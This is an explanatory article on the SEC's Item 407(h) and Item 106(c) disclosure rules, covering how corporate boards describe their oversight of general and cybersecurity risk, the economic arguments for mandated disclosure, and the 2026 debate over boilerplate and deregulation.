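# Mandatory disclosure of how corporate boards oversee risk, and what it tells readers

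## What the two rules require companies to say about the board and risk

Companies whose shares trade on US stock exchanges must publicly describe each year how their boards of directors oversee risk. Two rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that sets disclosure requirements for listed companies, require this. Item 407(h), which took effect in February 2010, covers risk in general, and Item 106, which companies have had to follow since the end of 2023, covers cybersecurity. Both are in Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of the non-financial matters that companies must describe in their filings. A company must describe whatever arrangement it has, but neither rule requires its board to oversee risk in any particular way.

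People who deal with these descriptions disagree about their value. Some think they inform investors. Others consider them boilerplate, standard wording that could appear unchanged in many companies' filings. A third group thinks their value lies in what the duty to publish makes boards do and in what the text provides to courts.

### Boards, filings and materiality

Shareholders elect a small board of directors to oversee the company. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook Chapter 2*, the board sets the main policies, decides the company's strategic direction, and approves the hiring, firing and pay of the executives who run the business day to day. Committees of a few directors each do much of the work. Listed companies normally have an audit committee, which reviews the accounts and deals with the outside auditors, a compensation committee for executive pay,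 and a nominating committee that looks for new directors. Some add a committee for risk or technology. At companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the audit committee must discuss the company's policies on assessing and managing risk, according to the legal publisher Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025), although other committees may share the oversight.

Lawyers distinguish risk management from risk oversight. Managers handle risks directly, for example by patching computers, buying insurance, or hedging against a falling currency. Directors supervise how managers do this. The law firm Wachtell Lipton wrote in a memo published by Lawdragon (2024) that boards "cannot and should not be involved in day-to-day risk management" but should actively monitor the main risks.

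The two rules require disclosures in different documents, the proxy statement and Form 10-K. Companies send shareholders the proxy statement before the annual meeting at which directors stand for election. Most shareholders don't attend and instead vote by proxy, authorizing someone else to cast their votes. The proxy statement introduces the candidates and describes executive pay and how the board works. An SEC list called Schedule 14A specifies what it must contain. Form 10-K is the annual report that a company files with the SEC, covering its business, risks, lawsuits and audited accounts. Both documents are public. Pension funds and fund managers use proxy statements to decide how to vote, and proxy advisers such as Glass Lewis use them to recommend how shareholders should vote. Analysts, lenders and prospective shareholders mainly read the 10-K. SEC staff review both documents.

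Whether a company has to disclose something often depends on whether it is material. A fact is material under the Supreme Court's test, set out in *TSC Industries v. Northway* and later cases, if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's decision, or if disclosing it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The same computer breach may therefore be material for a small online shop and trivial for a large bank. Item 407(h) has no materiality test, so every company that files the relevant document has to answer it.

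### The 2009 rule

The financial crisis prompted Item 407(h). In July 2009 the SEC proposed a package of new disclosures, and its *Proxy Disclosure and Solicitation Enhancements* (2009) cited the market turmoil of the preceding eighteen months as a reason for companies to disclose more about whatever adds to their risk. Most of that argument concerned pay. Critics had blamed bonus schemes at large financial firms for rewarding quick profits while ignoring the losses that might follow, and the SEC wanted companies to discuss such incentives. The board's role in handling risk was one short item in the package, which also covered directors' qualifications, the reporting of stock awards and pay consultants' conflicts of interest.

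The proposal would have made companies describe the board's role in the "risk management process." Several commenters objected that managers manage risk and the board's job is to oversee the managers. The SEC agreed and changed the phrase to "risk oversight" in *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements* (2009), the December release that adopted the final rule. It also changed "company leadership structure" to "board leadership structure," because commenters feared that companies would otherwise describe their management hierarchy.

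Under the proposed wording, a company might reasonably have described its risk department, its controls and how the directors fit in, but the final wording requires it to describe only what the directors do. Some commenters, including the American Bar Association and JPMorgan, had argued that the board's role would make more sense inside a full account of risk management, and wanted to let companies put it in the 10-K and refer to it from the proxy statement. The SEC kept the board's role as a separate item. Most commenters on this part of the package supported it, though some opponents called the wording vague and predicted boilerplate.

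The adopted paragraph first requires companies to describe "briefly" how the board is led, and in particular whether the chief executive also chairs it. If one person holds both posts, the company must disclose whether it has a lead independent director, an outside director who chairs meetings of the independent directors, and what that person does. It must also explain why the arrangement suits its circumstances. Only the last sentence, which is 36 words long, covers risk. It requires the company to disclose "the extent of the board's role in the risk oversight of the registrant" ("registrant" is the SEC's word for a company that files with it) and the effect of that role on the board's leadership structure. The sentence gives one example of what to disclose about the board's role, which is how the board administers its oversight.

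The SEC gave examples of what to disclose but meant to leave companies latitude. It wrote that a company might explain whether the whole board, a risk committee or the audit committee oversees risk. Companies "may want to address" whether the people who supervise daily risk management report directly to the board or to a committee. The SEC added that it did not intend to influence companies' choice of leadership structure.

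An imaginary manufacturer whose chief executive also chairs the board would have to describe the lead independent director's duties and explain why it combines the two top jobs. It could then add that the full board oversees risk, that the audit committee handles financial risk and reports back, and that the leadership structure supports this division of work. The wording does not require it to disclose which risks the directors discussed, how long they spent on them, what managers told them or whether anything changed as a result. A neighboring paragraph, Item 407(b), does require the company to report how many meetings the board and its audit, nominating and compensation committees held during the year, according to *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A reader could therefore learn that the audit committee met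 nine times, but not how many of those meetings dealt with risk.

In 2009, the SEC also dropped a proposed requirement that companies discuss each director's "risk assessment skills" as part of the director's qualifications, after commenters objected to singling those skills out. It said companies must still mention such skills if they were among the reasons for choosing the director.

The agency's staff has sometimes asked companies for more detail than the rule's text requires. *Staff Comments* (2023), citing a review by the law firm Orrick, reports that the staff sent about three dozen letters in 2022 asking companies to expand their Item 407(h) descriptions. In Orrick's reading, the staff expected companies to discuss whether and why their boards keep direct responsibility for certain material risks, particularly cybersecurity.

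### From guidance to a rule on cybersecurity

Before it adopted Item 106, the SEC had spent more than a decade applying its existing rules to cybersecurity. In 2011 the staff of its Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews company filings, issued guidance noting that no existing requirement referred to cybersecurity but that several could oblige a company to disclose a cyber risk or an attack (SEC, 2023). These included the 10-K's sections on risk factors, the company's business and its legal proceedings, and the discussion in which managers explain the year's results.

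In 2018 the Commission itself issued guidance that repeated and extended the staff's advice, addressed trading by insiders who know of an attack before the public does, and covered Item 407 for the first time. The Commission wrote that a description of how the board engages with managers on cybersecurity helps investors assess how the board carries out its oversight. The guidance linked the 2009 rule to cybersecurity five years before there was a separate rule on that risk.

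Guidance can only interpret existing duties, and the SEC came to think that this was not enough. Its staff found that companies differed widely in how specifically they described the cause, scope and effect of attacks, and that some mixed their cyber risks in with unrelated matters, where investors had trouble finding them. In March 2022 the SEC proposed new rules, citing the economy's growing dependence on electronic systems, a rise in attacks that it linked to remote work, outside technology suppliers and ransomware, and the mounting cost to the companies attacked. One opponent argued that the filings ought to differ if each company judges its own case.

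More than 150 comment letters followed. Most were about a different part of the package, the duty to report a material cyberattack within four business days of judging it material. That duty went into Form 8-K, which companies use to report news that cannot wait for the annual report. The rest went into a new Item 106. Its paragraph (b) covers the company's processes for handling cyber risk, and paragraph (c), on governance, is the one that concerns the board.

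### Item 106(c), element by element

The paragraph has one part on the board and another on management. The part on the board contains these elements:

- The company must describe the board's oversight of risks from cybersecurity threats. The SEC defines a threat broadly, as any potential unauthorized occurrence on or through the company's information systems that may harm their confidentiality, integrity or availability, or that of the data in them. Systems that a supplier owns and the company uses count too.
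- If a committee or subcommittee is responsible for that oversight, the company must identify it.
- The company must describe the processes by which the board or the committee learns about these risks.

The part on management requires a description of the managers' role in assessing and managing material risks from cybersecurity threats. The SEC attached a list of details for companies to consider, which it called non-exclusive:

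- which positions or committees are responsible, and what relevant expertise the people in them have;
- how those people learn about and monitor the prevention, detection, mitigation and remediation of incidents;
- whether they report to the board or to one of its committees.

The part of the cybersecurity rule on the board does not contain the word "material", which the SEC added to the part on management after receiving comments. A company that sees no material cyber risk in its business therefore still has to describe its board's oversight. But the rule does not presume that this oversight is substantial. The SEC called its rules "indifferent" to whether, and how far, a company has chosen to manage a cyber risk.

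An adequate answer from the imaginary manufacturer might take one short paragraph. It would say that the audit committee oversees cybersecurity risk, that the chief information security officer, who has held similar posts for fifteen years, briefs the committee, and that the committee's chair passes on the main points to the full board. This is more specific than the manufacturer's answer under Item 407(h), since it identifies a committee, a responsible manager and how they communicate. The manufacturer may leave out how often the briefings take place.

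### What the SEC removed from the 2022 proposal

The proposal would also have required companies to disclose how often the board discusses cybersecurity and how often the responsible managers report to it. The SEC dropped both requirements from the final rule. A number of commenters had said the proposed governance disclosures were too granular to help anyone make a decision, and some of them asked for a high-level explanation instead. The SEC said it was balancing investors' needs against the concern that the proposal might inadvertently push companies toward specific or inflexible ways of organizing themselves. That concern is understandable, because readers would compare the published counts, and a board with a low count would have a reason to schedule meetings just for the filing. But frequency was the only element in the part on the board that would have produced a number. The SEC noted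 that some companies might still mention it when describing how their boards stay informed.

In the same round of streamlining, the SEC also removed a question about whether and how the board considers cyber risk as part of business strategy, risk management and financial oversight. It gave no separate explanation. It also dropped a question about whether the company has a chief information security officer, reasoning that naming the responsible managers would normally reveal this.

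The most disputed proposal, Item 407(j), would have required companies to disclose any cybersecurity expertise among their directors. It did not define expertise but listed criteria such as work experience and certifications. A safe harbor would have protected directors named as experts from greater legal liability than other directors faced. Supporters argued that shareholders need the information to cast informed votes. Opponents replied that cybersecurity is not fundamentally different from the other technical risks that boards oversee without specialists. They also expected the rule to push companies to recruit experts, who were in short supply, and feared that hackers or foreign governments would target the named directors. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee supported the rest of the governance disclosure but recommended that the agency reconsider this part.

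The SEC withdrew the proposal to require disclosure of directors' cybersecurity expertise. It accepted that managers do most of the work of designing and running cybersecurity, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee it well, "as they do with other sophisticated technical matters." It added that directors' expertise might not be material at every company, and that a company that thinks such expertise necessary would probably mention it. This was the second time that a proposal to tell readers something about directors' competence to judge risk was dropped after comments. Item 106 requires companies to describe their managers' expertise in detail, but not their directors'.

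### Which companies, and in which document

| | Item 407(h) | Item 106(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk in general | Risks from cybersecurity threats |
| Where the answer appears | Proxy statement | Form 10-K, in the section headed Item 1C |
| First applied | 2010 season of annual meetings | Annual reports for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2023 |
| Small companies | No exemption | No exemption |
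| Foreign companies that report on Form 20-F | Outside the rule | Equivalent disclosure in Form 20-F |
| First registration statement of an ordinary company | Not required | Not required |

Several commenters wanted to merge the two disclosures or let companies put both in the proxy statement, and one thought the new board paragraph duplicated Item 407(h). The SEC disagreed because Item 407(h) concerns how a board administers its oversight of risk generally, while Item 106 concerns one specific risk, cybersecurity. It also said that governance information in a proxy statement serves shareholders deciding how to vote, while the cybersecurity disclosure serves investors weighing the risk of their investment. Where the two overlap, a company may refer to the text in one filing instead of repeating it in the other. Companies must also tag the Item 106 disclosure in machine-readable form, beginning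 with fiscal years that ended on or after December 15, 2024, so that software can extract and compare the answers of thousands of companies.

The SEC considered exempting small companies from each rule and decided against it. In 2009 it argued that investors in small companies would benefit from the same information, and in 2023 that small companies may face cyber risks as great as those of larger ones. It did exempt issuers of asset-backed securities from the 2023 rules, because they are typically shells that hold loans or similar assets and have no information systems of their own. Item 106 also does not apply to Canadian companies that qualify to report under Canadian standards on Form 40-F. Other foreign companies file the equivalent description on Form 20-F. Item 407(h) does not apply to them because they are exempt from the US proxy rules.

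A company that sells shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, and neither rule requires that statement to describe how the board oversees risk. The 2009 release changed registration statements, but for ordinary companies the changes concerned other matters, such as directors' qualifications. The SEC put the risk oversight requirement in Item 7 of Schedule 14A and did not list Form S-1 among the forms it amended. Item 407 mentions Form S-1 only in connection with directors' independence. Investors in an initial public offering therefore have no right to a description of the board's risk oversight until the company's first proxy statement for an election of directors. The SEC did add the same requirement to the registration forms for mutual funds and other investment funds.

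The Investor Advisory Committee recommended requiring Item 106 disclosures in registration statements, but the SEC declined, to limit the burden on companies. It reminded companies that they should still consider whether their cyber risks are material when they prepare a registration statement. A newly listed company therefore first makes the Item 106 disclosures in its first annual report.

In August 2026, Item 407(h) still had its 2009 wording. The SEC has since begun to rewrite many of the rules around it. In September 2026 it proposed to abolish the rule that lets shareholders place their own proposals in a company's proxy materials and to simplify how companies solicit votes, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November,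 would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 407 or Item 106. Item 106 may also change, since Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, has suggested streamlining it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

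## The case that the disclosure helps investors

The SEC justified both rules by their benefits to shareholders. In 2009 it wrote that investors would be better able to judge whether a board oversees risk appropriately, and could then move money toward companies whose boards pay enough attention to it. In 2023 a majority of the commissioners made a longer version of this argument for cybersecurity. Commissioner Hester Peirce (2023) objected in her dissent, *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, that the Commission had failed to explain why it needed the rule. The majority's explanation starts from a familiar economic problem, that managers know more about a company than its shareholders do.

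### What hidden information costs a company

Managers know which computer systems are out of date, how long the last attack went unnoticed and whether the directors asked about it, but an outside shareholder knows none of this. Economists call this gap information asymmetry.

Five companies could look identical to investors even though their shares are worth $80, $85, $90, $95 and $100 because their boards supervise risk with differing care. Investors who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $90, for any of them. If the best company raises money by selling new shares, it has to issue about 11 percent more than it would if investors knew the truth, at the expense of its existing owners. The worst company gets $10 a share too much, so the errors cancel out across the five companies.

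A second cost, which does not cancel out, comes from the risk that the person selling a share knows something bad about it. Dealers protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and by moving those prices sharply when a large order arrives. A pension fund that will one day have to sell a large holding expects to lose money on the sale, so it pays less for the shares. This raises the company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for their money.

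In Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia's model (*Disclosure, Liquidity, and the Cost of Capital*, 1991), a company that publishes more narrows the information gap between investors. Its shares become easier to trade, and the extra demand from large investors pushes up the price. As the gap shrinks, though, some dealers leave the market, so the price peaks while a small gap remains.

The SEC relied on the same reasoning for Item 106. It argued that more credible disclosure would reduce the discount that investors demand, make shares easier to trade and so lower the cost of capital. An opponent of the rule cited the SEC's own proposal, which had suggested that companies without cybersecurity programs might face a higher cost of capital once they had to disclose. By 2023 the SEC no longer believed this, because a cyberattack usually hits one company and not the whole market. Investors who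 learned of weak defenses would expect lower profits from that company and mark down its shares, without demanding a higher return. The SEC added that the price might not move at all if investors had already guessed that the defenses were weak. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that markets barely reacted to the first Item 106 disclosures, which could have confirmed what investors believed or given them no useful information.

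The SEC cited a study of share prices after companies announced cyberattacks as evidence that cybersecurity affects share value. Over three days, the shares fell on average 0.84 percent relative to comparable stocks, an average loss of $495 million per attack. One commenter thought the drop was too small to matter. The SEC replied that the figure excluded market-wide movements on those days. Attacks evidently cost shareholders money, but the study did not test whether a description of the board's oversight would have helped anyone predict which companies would suffer.

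### Why good companies might disclose without a rule

If the best company's shares trade $10 too low because investors know too little about it, the company has a reason to tell them more. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers how strong this incentive can be, assuming that a seller can stay silent but cannot lie and that buyers know the seller has the information.

In the example, the companies worth $95 and $100 disclose first, because investors would otherwise value them at the $90 average. Investors then know that any silent company is one of the other three, which are worth $85 on average, so the $90 company discloses too. The remaining two are worth $82.50 on average, so the $85 company discloses. Only the $80 company is still silent, and investors can infer what it is worth. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked perfectly, investors would always treat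 silence as bad news, and a disclosure rule would be unnecessary.

Unraveling can stop early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose it costs each company $3 a share in lawyers' fees, managers' time and information that helps hackers. The three best companies still gain by disclosing. The $85 company would get $82 by disclosing and $82.50 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and investors can't tell the two weakest companies apart. Verrecchia analyzed such costs in 1983. Two years later Ronald Dye showed that unraveling also stalls if investors are unsure whether managers have anything to report, because a silent company may not be hiding bad news.

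The SEC made the same point as Dye in discussing cyberattacks. Before 2023, investors who heard nothing from a company could not know whether it had avoided an attack or had not disclosed one. If companies must report every material attack, investors can take silence as a sign that none has occurred. This argument is weaker for board oversight, since directors always know how they supervise risk and investors are aware of this.

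The SEC's other reasons apply more directly to the board. Managers may withhold news that they expect to hurt the share price, even when shareholders would want it. A company deciding on its own what to disclose also weighs only its own costs and benefits. Its description is more useful when readers can compare it with those of its competitors, but the company gains nothing from making other companies' filings easier to judge.

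Without set topics, the SEC wrote, companies may disclose "only the strongest aspects" of their cybersecurity. Investors would notice if a company published nothing, but they are less likely to notice that three paragraphs on encryption and staff training never mention who reports to the board. A rule that lists topics makes such gaps visible.

The assumption that sellers cannot lie is the most problematic one for descriptions of a board. Directors who question the head of security for two hours and directors who sit through ten slides can both truthfully write that the audit committee receives regular reports on cybersecurity. The law punishes materially false statements in SEC filings, but neither board has made one. A mandate can make companies disclose and set the topics they must cover, but it can help readers tell careful boards from careless ones only if it requires facts that a careless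 board could not honestly state.

Corporate disclosure before Item 106 looks like unraveling that stopped partway. According to figures the SEC cited, 95 percent of the Fortune 100, the US companies with the highest revenue, reported a focus on cybersecurity in the risk oversight section of their proxy statements in the period ending in May 2022, up from 76 percent in 2018. Among all domestic companies that filed a Form 10-K in 2022, only about 73 percent disclosed anything about cybersecurity, whether attacks, risks or governance. The two measures differ, so the gap is only a rough guide. But the theory does predict that large companies disclose more, since they gain most from attracting large investors and can bear the cost most easily.

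### A common place and a common set of questions

Before the 2023 rule, investors had to search for what companies wrote about cyber risk, and one commenter called the existing disclosure "piecemeal." The SEC expected that Item 1C would make this information easier to find and that its list of topics would make companies' disclosures comparable.

The SEC expected that machine-readable tags would also let software mark what a company had changed since the previous year. A reader could then spot that a committee had lost responsibility for cybersecurity, or that a sentence about outside assessors had disappeared. The evidence for tagging came from studies of financial statements, which found that tags narrowed the information gap by making data easier to process. The SEC acknowledged that those studies did not cover disclosures outside the financial statements, such as Item 1C, which is largely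 prose.

The SEC also acknowledged the main objection to a common format, that readers would gain less from comparing companies' disclosures if they became too uniform. It believed that Item 106 required enough detail about each company's circumstances to limit this problem.

The SEC could not quantify the benefit. To estimate how much the rule would correct share prices, it would have needed to know what the shares were really worth and how far the market price was from that value, and it had neither figure. One commenter suggested using existing models of cyber disclosure to measure the pricing error but did not suggest any data. The SEC could not quantify most of the costs either. Another commenter estimated the costs at $22,300 to $37,500 a year for each company, which the SEC thought a large overestimate, partly because it had since dropped some of the proposed requirements.

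For the 2009 rule, the SEC assumed that each company would spend six hours a year describing its board's leadership and role in risk oversight, and estimated the total cost at about $12 million, or $1,500 per filing. It did not estimate the benefit in dollars, but at that price the disclosure would not have to improve many decisions to be worth having.

### What investors said they wanted

Pension funds and their associations have supported both rules. During the 2009 consultation, the Council of Institutional Investors (2009), whose member pension funds held more than $3 trillion, said the financial crisis had made the need for full disclosure about leadership, pay and risk "more urgent than ever". It argued that transparency makes companies more accountable and encourages them to think further ahead. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's oil fund, also supported a separate disclosure on risk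 oversight, and the SEC said such comments had persuaded it.

The most detailed evidence that investors needed this disclosure came from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network with over 4,800 signatories in 2022. PRI's *Consultation Response* (2022) describes how 55 institutional investors questioned 53 companies about cybersecurity between 2017 and 2019. Outsiders can't inspect a company's networks, so the investors treated governance as a stand-in for resilience. PRI called the board's commitment to cybersecurity "a good litmus test" of a company's whole approach. The investors concluded that they could not tell from public disclosures whether a company's governance was adequate, or which companies managed the risk and which neglected it. Companies often left out what information on cybersecurity reached the board and how directors evaluated it, which the investors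 considered critical.

The project showed that voluntary disclosure had failed a group of motivated readers, but it is weaker evidence for the rule the SEC later adopted. Item 106 requires companies to describe how the board learns about cyber risks, though it does not expressly require them to explain how directors evaluate what they hear. PRI also wanted companies to disclose how their boards get cybersecurity expertise, whether through a director, training or outside advisers. The Council and CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, supported disclosure of expertise too. The SEC dropped that requirement, so the investors wrote in support of a more demanding rule than the one that now applies.

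Shareholders did not all seem equally interested in cyber risk. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said in 2022 that "investors want to know more" about how companies manage it, as quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Votes to Propose New Rules for Cybersecurity Disclosure and Incident Reporting*. But one commenter that surveyed its members told the SEC that only 10 to 20 percent of 192 respondents had received shareholder questions or requests on various cybersecurity topics, and that 64.3 percent reported no contact with investors on them. A few large funds may account for most of the demand. Supporters of a mandate can reply that this is a reason to have one, because when a fund questions a company privately, other shareholders do not hear the answers. CalPERS (2022) argued that private individuals as well as large institutions should have the information they need to vote and invest.

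### What a shareholder can do with it

Investors can use the disclosure most directly in voting. The Council of Institutional Investors (2022) wrote that its members needed the proposed information "to cast informed votes on directors." It wanted to know whether directors understand the managers' cybersecurity strategy, learn where the weaknesses are and support reasonable spending on protection. Item 106 requires a company to identify the committee responsible for cybersecurity, so after a badly handled attack a fund can look up that committee's members and vote against them instead of the whole board. CalPERS told the SEC that it had already voted in line with the Council's recommendations on how boards should handle cyber risk.

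Shareholders can also press the board between elections by writing to directors or meeting them, and the published description gives them something to ask about. If a company reports that the audit committee oversees cybersecurity, a fund can ask how often the committee discusses it and what it has changed, details that neither rule requires. The SEC made a similar point in 2009 about directors' qualifications, another disclosure in the same package, saying that investors disappointed by what they read might try to exert more influence on the managers or the board, and so raise the value of their shares.

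Dissatisfied shareholders can sell, which is how the SEC expects capital to move toward better-run companies. A fund that tracks a market index can vote and argue, but it can't easily sell because it has to hold whatever is in the index. In an April 2026 letter to the SEC, CalPERS described itself as a "universal, long-term owner" and argued that information a short-term trader would consider immaterial can still be useful to such an owner.

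In January 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, announced a review of Regulation S-K. In its response, CalPERS rejected the premise that investors suffer from information overload, since large funds use software to process long filings. As You Sow (2026), a group that represents shareholders, warned that weakening Regulation S-K would make it harder to evaluate risks and hold companies accountable. Principles-based requirements, unlike detailed ones, state an aim and let each company decide how to meet it. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, saw them as most useful when disclosure is mandatory, so that companies can tailor their answers but cannot decline to give one.

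## The case that the disclosure becomes boilerplate and should be cut back

Opponents of the two rules doubt that companies will write anything specific enough to help investors. Law firms predicted boilerplate in 2009, and commenters gave similar warnings about cybersecurity disclosures in 2022. But the SEC expected Item 106's detailed requirements to limit the problem.

In April, after two years of filings, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a large business lobby, told the SEC that it had been skeptical of Item 106 from the start and that many of its concerns "have been proved out." In May a committee of securities lawyers at the American Bar Association (2026) told the SEC that the answers "have largely been boilerplate" and give no deeper insight into how a company prepares for or would respond to an attack. Both groups want fewer requirements. The lawyers did not count the filings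 they considered generic, but researchers have measured how similar companies' descriptions are.

### Why companies write the same words

Companies' lawyers most often cite fear of lawsuits as the reason for boilerplate. Suppose a company writes that its audit committee reviews a security report every month. The committee skips March, and in April attackers steal customer records. Shareholders who sue can quote the sentence as a false statement. They would find it much harder to disprove a statement that the committee receives "regular reports."

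In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders can sue over a half-truth, but not a pure omission, under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main antifraud rule. A lawyer checking a draft therefore sees much more risk in adding any detail than in leaving it out.

The same fear makes companies lengthen their risk factors, the section of the 10-K under Item 105 that lists what could go wrong. In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten the section by requiring companies to add a summary if it exceeds 15 pages. The American Securities Association (2026), which represents regional financial firms, cites research by Deloitte and the University of Southern California showing that 79 percent of S&P 500 companies lengthened their risk factors afterwards. According to the American Bar Association's committee, the typical summary is a list of the section's own subheadings.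 Generic wording does not fully protect companies, since plaintiffs' lawyers sometimes cite boilerplate risk factors in court as admissions.

Companies also copy one another's disclosures. Someone drafting a company's first Item 1C had no earlier version to start from, and the easiest guide was what competitors had filed. A description that resembles the competitors' is unlikely to draw questions from SEC staff or analysts, while an unusual one might. Law firms advise many companies, so wording that has passed SEC review for one client is an obvious choice for the next.

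In later years the drafter starts from last year's text. Changing it takes time and approvals, and machine-readable tags make changes easy to spot. A company that replaces "quarterly briefings" with "briefings" may have to explain why, a problem it avoids by never writing "quarterly." The American Bar Association's committee described the same result in another disclosure, on companies' dealings with their own insiders, where the text has "little to no annual variation."

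The rule itself causes some of the boilerplate. Item 106(b) suggests that companies address whether they use outside assessors or consultants and whether they have processes for risks from suppliers. Most large companies can answer yes to both. The American Bar Association's committee thinks this list encourages generic answers and wants the SEC to delete it.

### Secrecy and attackers

Companies also have a security reason to keep the details from the public. In April 2026 five trade associations of banks and securities firms, among them the American Bankers Association and SIFMA, asked the SEC to rescind Item 106. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) summarizes their argument that describing how a company assesses and manages cyber threats means publishing details that attackers could exploit. An attacker might learn from a filing that a company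 never hires outside testers, or that it depends on one supplier to monitor its network. In 2023 the SEC had asked companies to describe their "processes" instead of their policies and procedures, partly so that they would not have to publish operational details.

The argument is strongest against paragraph (b), which covers those processes. It is weaker against paragraph (c), since an attacker gains little from knowing that the head of security briefs the audit committee, or even how many times.

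The associations also complained that Item 106 produces boilerplate that fails to inform investors yet still creates security risks. A sentence too general to help an investor will rarely help an attacker, but both complaints could be true of thousands of filings taken together, if most companies write generic text and a few candidly describe a weakness. Attackers can search for those few filings, but investors would also learn the most from them. A company that removes whatever might help an attacker therefore also removes some of what investors would most like to know.

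### What a reader can infer from a standard sentence

The more a sentence should change a reader's belief about a company's actual oversight, the more informative it is. That depends on how much more often well-supervised companies could truthfully write it than badly supervised ones. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose an investor thinks a company's board is equally likely to be good or weak at overseeing risk. The company then writes that "the audit committee receives regular reports" on cybersecurity. Suppose also that 95 percent of good boards and 90 percent of weak boards could truthfully publish this sentence. Out of 100 good boards and 100 weak ones, 185 would publish it, and 95 of those would be good. The investor should therefore raise the probability that the board is good from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

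Suppose the company instead writes that the committee discussed cybersecurity at six of its eight meetings and delayed a product launch until engineers had replaced an outdated payment system. If 40 percent of good boards and 5 percent of weak ones could truthfully make such a statement, 45 of the 200 would publish it, and 40 of those would be good. The investor's confidence that the board is good should rise to 89 percent.

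| Invented example | Good boards that could write it | Weak boards that could write it | Belief after reading it | Belief if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Receives regular reports" | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Six of eight meetings, launch delayed | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

The last column assumes that every company that can write the standard sentence does so. The sentence then has some use, because an investor who finds a company that does not claim even regular reports should lower the estimate from 50 to 33 percent. Few companies would leave the sentence out, however, so investors would rarely learn anything this way. In practice, a missing detailed statement is a weaker signal than the table suggests, because many good boards omit such details on their lawyers' advice.

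A page of generic sentences gives the investor hardly more information than one. Ten sentences as generic as the first would raise the investor's belief to 63 percent if they were independent of one another, but they are not, because lawyers who can truthfully write one such sentence for a weak board can usually write the other nine.

The second statement's value also depends on its being voluntary. If the SEC required every company to report how often the committee discussed cybersecurity, weak boards would put the subject on more agendas. Suppose 80 percent of good boards and 60 percent of weak ones then reported six meetings. That number would raise the investor's estimate of the chance that the board is good to only 57 percent. Weak boards would find the product launch harder to imitate, because they would have to delay something their managers wanted.

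### The reformers' wider case

The complaint about boilerplate is part of a larger campaign by the SEC's current leaders to cut what companies have to disclose. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (January 2026), Atkins said the regulation had grown enormously since 1982. He accepted that it draws out material information but said it also produces "a plethora of undisputably immaterial information," and he cited Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning in *TSC Industries* about burying shareholders in trivial detail.

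A sentence that moves a reader's belief by one percentage point is hard to call material. But a shareholder could reasonably consider the board's actual conduct important and still find the published description of it useless, so the materiality objection applies more to what companies write about their boards than to the conduct itself.

The reformers' other objection is that disclosure rules can change how companies run themselves. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that Atkins and James Moloney, who heads the SEC division that reviews company filings, criticized "regulation by shaming" at a symposium in February and wanted the "minimum effective dose" of regulation. Item 106, for example, does not require a company to have a committee in charge of cybersecurity, but a company without one may set one up to avoid looking careless when it describes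 its board's oversight. The SEC would then have changed how the board works without ordering it to. In *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda on Modernizing Securities Regulation*, Uyeda named Item 106 among the requirements that are probably "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices" instead of drawing out material facts.

The American Bar Association's committee gave evidence that such pressure can work. Directors and executives must report their trades in their company's shares, and in 1987 more than half of these reports were over three days late. In 1991 the SEC adopted Item 405, which makes companies name the people who file late. Within three years the proportion of late reports fell to 5 percent. The committee says the rule had a significant effect but wants the SEC to abolish it because, in the committee's view, deterrence is not the purpose of Regulation S-K.

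Shaming could itself produce boilerplate, though the two complaints may seem contradictory because a rule that companies can satisfy with empty phrases should not put much pressure on them. If every company without a cybersecurity committee creates one, all companies can soon write the same sentence about it, and readers can no longer use that disclosure to tell them apart. The sentence also wouldn't show whether the new committees supervise anything.

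Groups that wrote to the SEC during the 2026 review made different requests about the two rules:

| Group | Item 106 (cybersecurity) | Item 407(h) (risk in general) |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Rescind it and rely on general rules | Stop requiring disclosure of the board's oversight of risk |
| Five trade associations, as summarized by Gharia | Rescind it, or narrow it to how cyber risk fits into overall risk management | No request; Item 407 would remain as a source of information |
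| American Bar Association committee | Delete it, or move it to the proxy statement and shorten paragraph (b) | No request among its five on Item 407 |
| American Securities Association | Merge it with the other annual cyber disclosures | End the Item 407 disclosures about board proceedings |

The American Bar Association committee's fallback proposal would keep paragraph (c) on governance unchanged and put it in the same document as the Item 407(h) description, as some commenters wanted in 2022. The committee objects to the parts of Item 407 that make a board justify having no nominating or compensation committee, which it considers an attempt to shame companies. Item 407(h) similarly makes a company explain why its leadership structure is appropriate, but the committee did not ask the SEC to remove that requirement.

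### What defenders can reply

Opponents of Item 106 say that investors would lose little without it, because other parts of Regulation S-K would still require companies to disclose material cyber risks. The Chamber and the five associations both list the items on the company's business, legal proceedings, risk factors, financial results and corporate governance. Of these, only the governance item requires companies to disclose what the board does, through Item 407(h), and the Chamber wants the SEC to drop that disclosure as well. If the SEC granted both of the Chamber's requests, neither rule would require a company to describe how its board supervises cyber risk.

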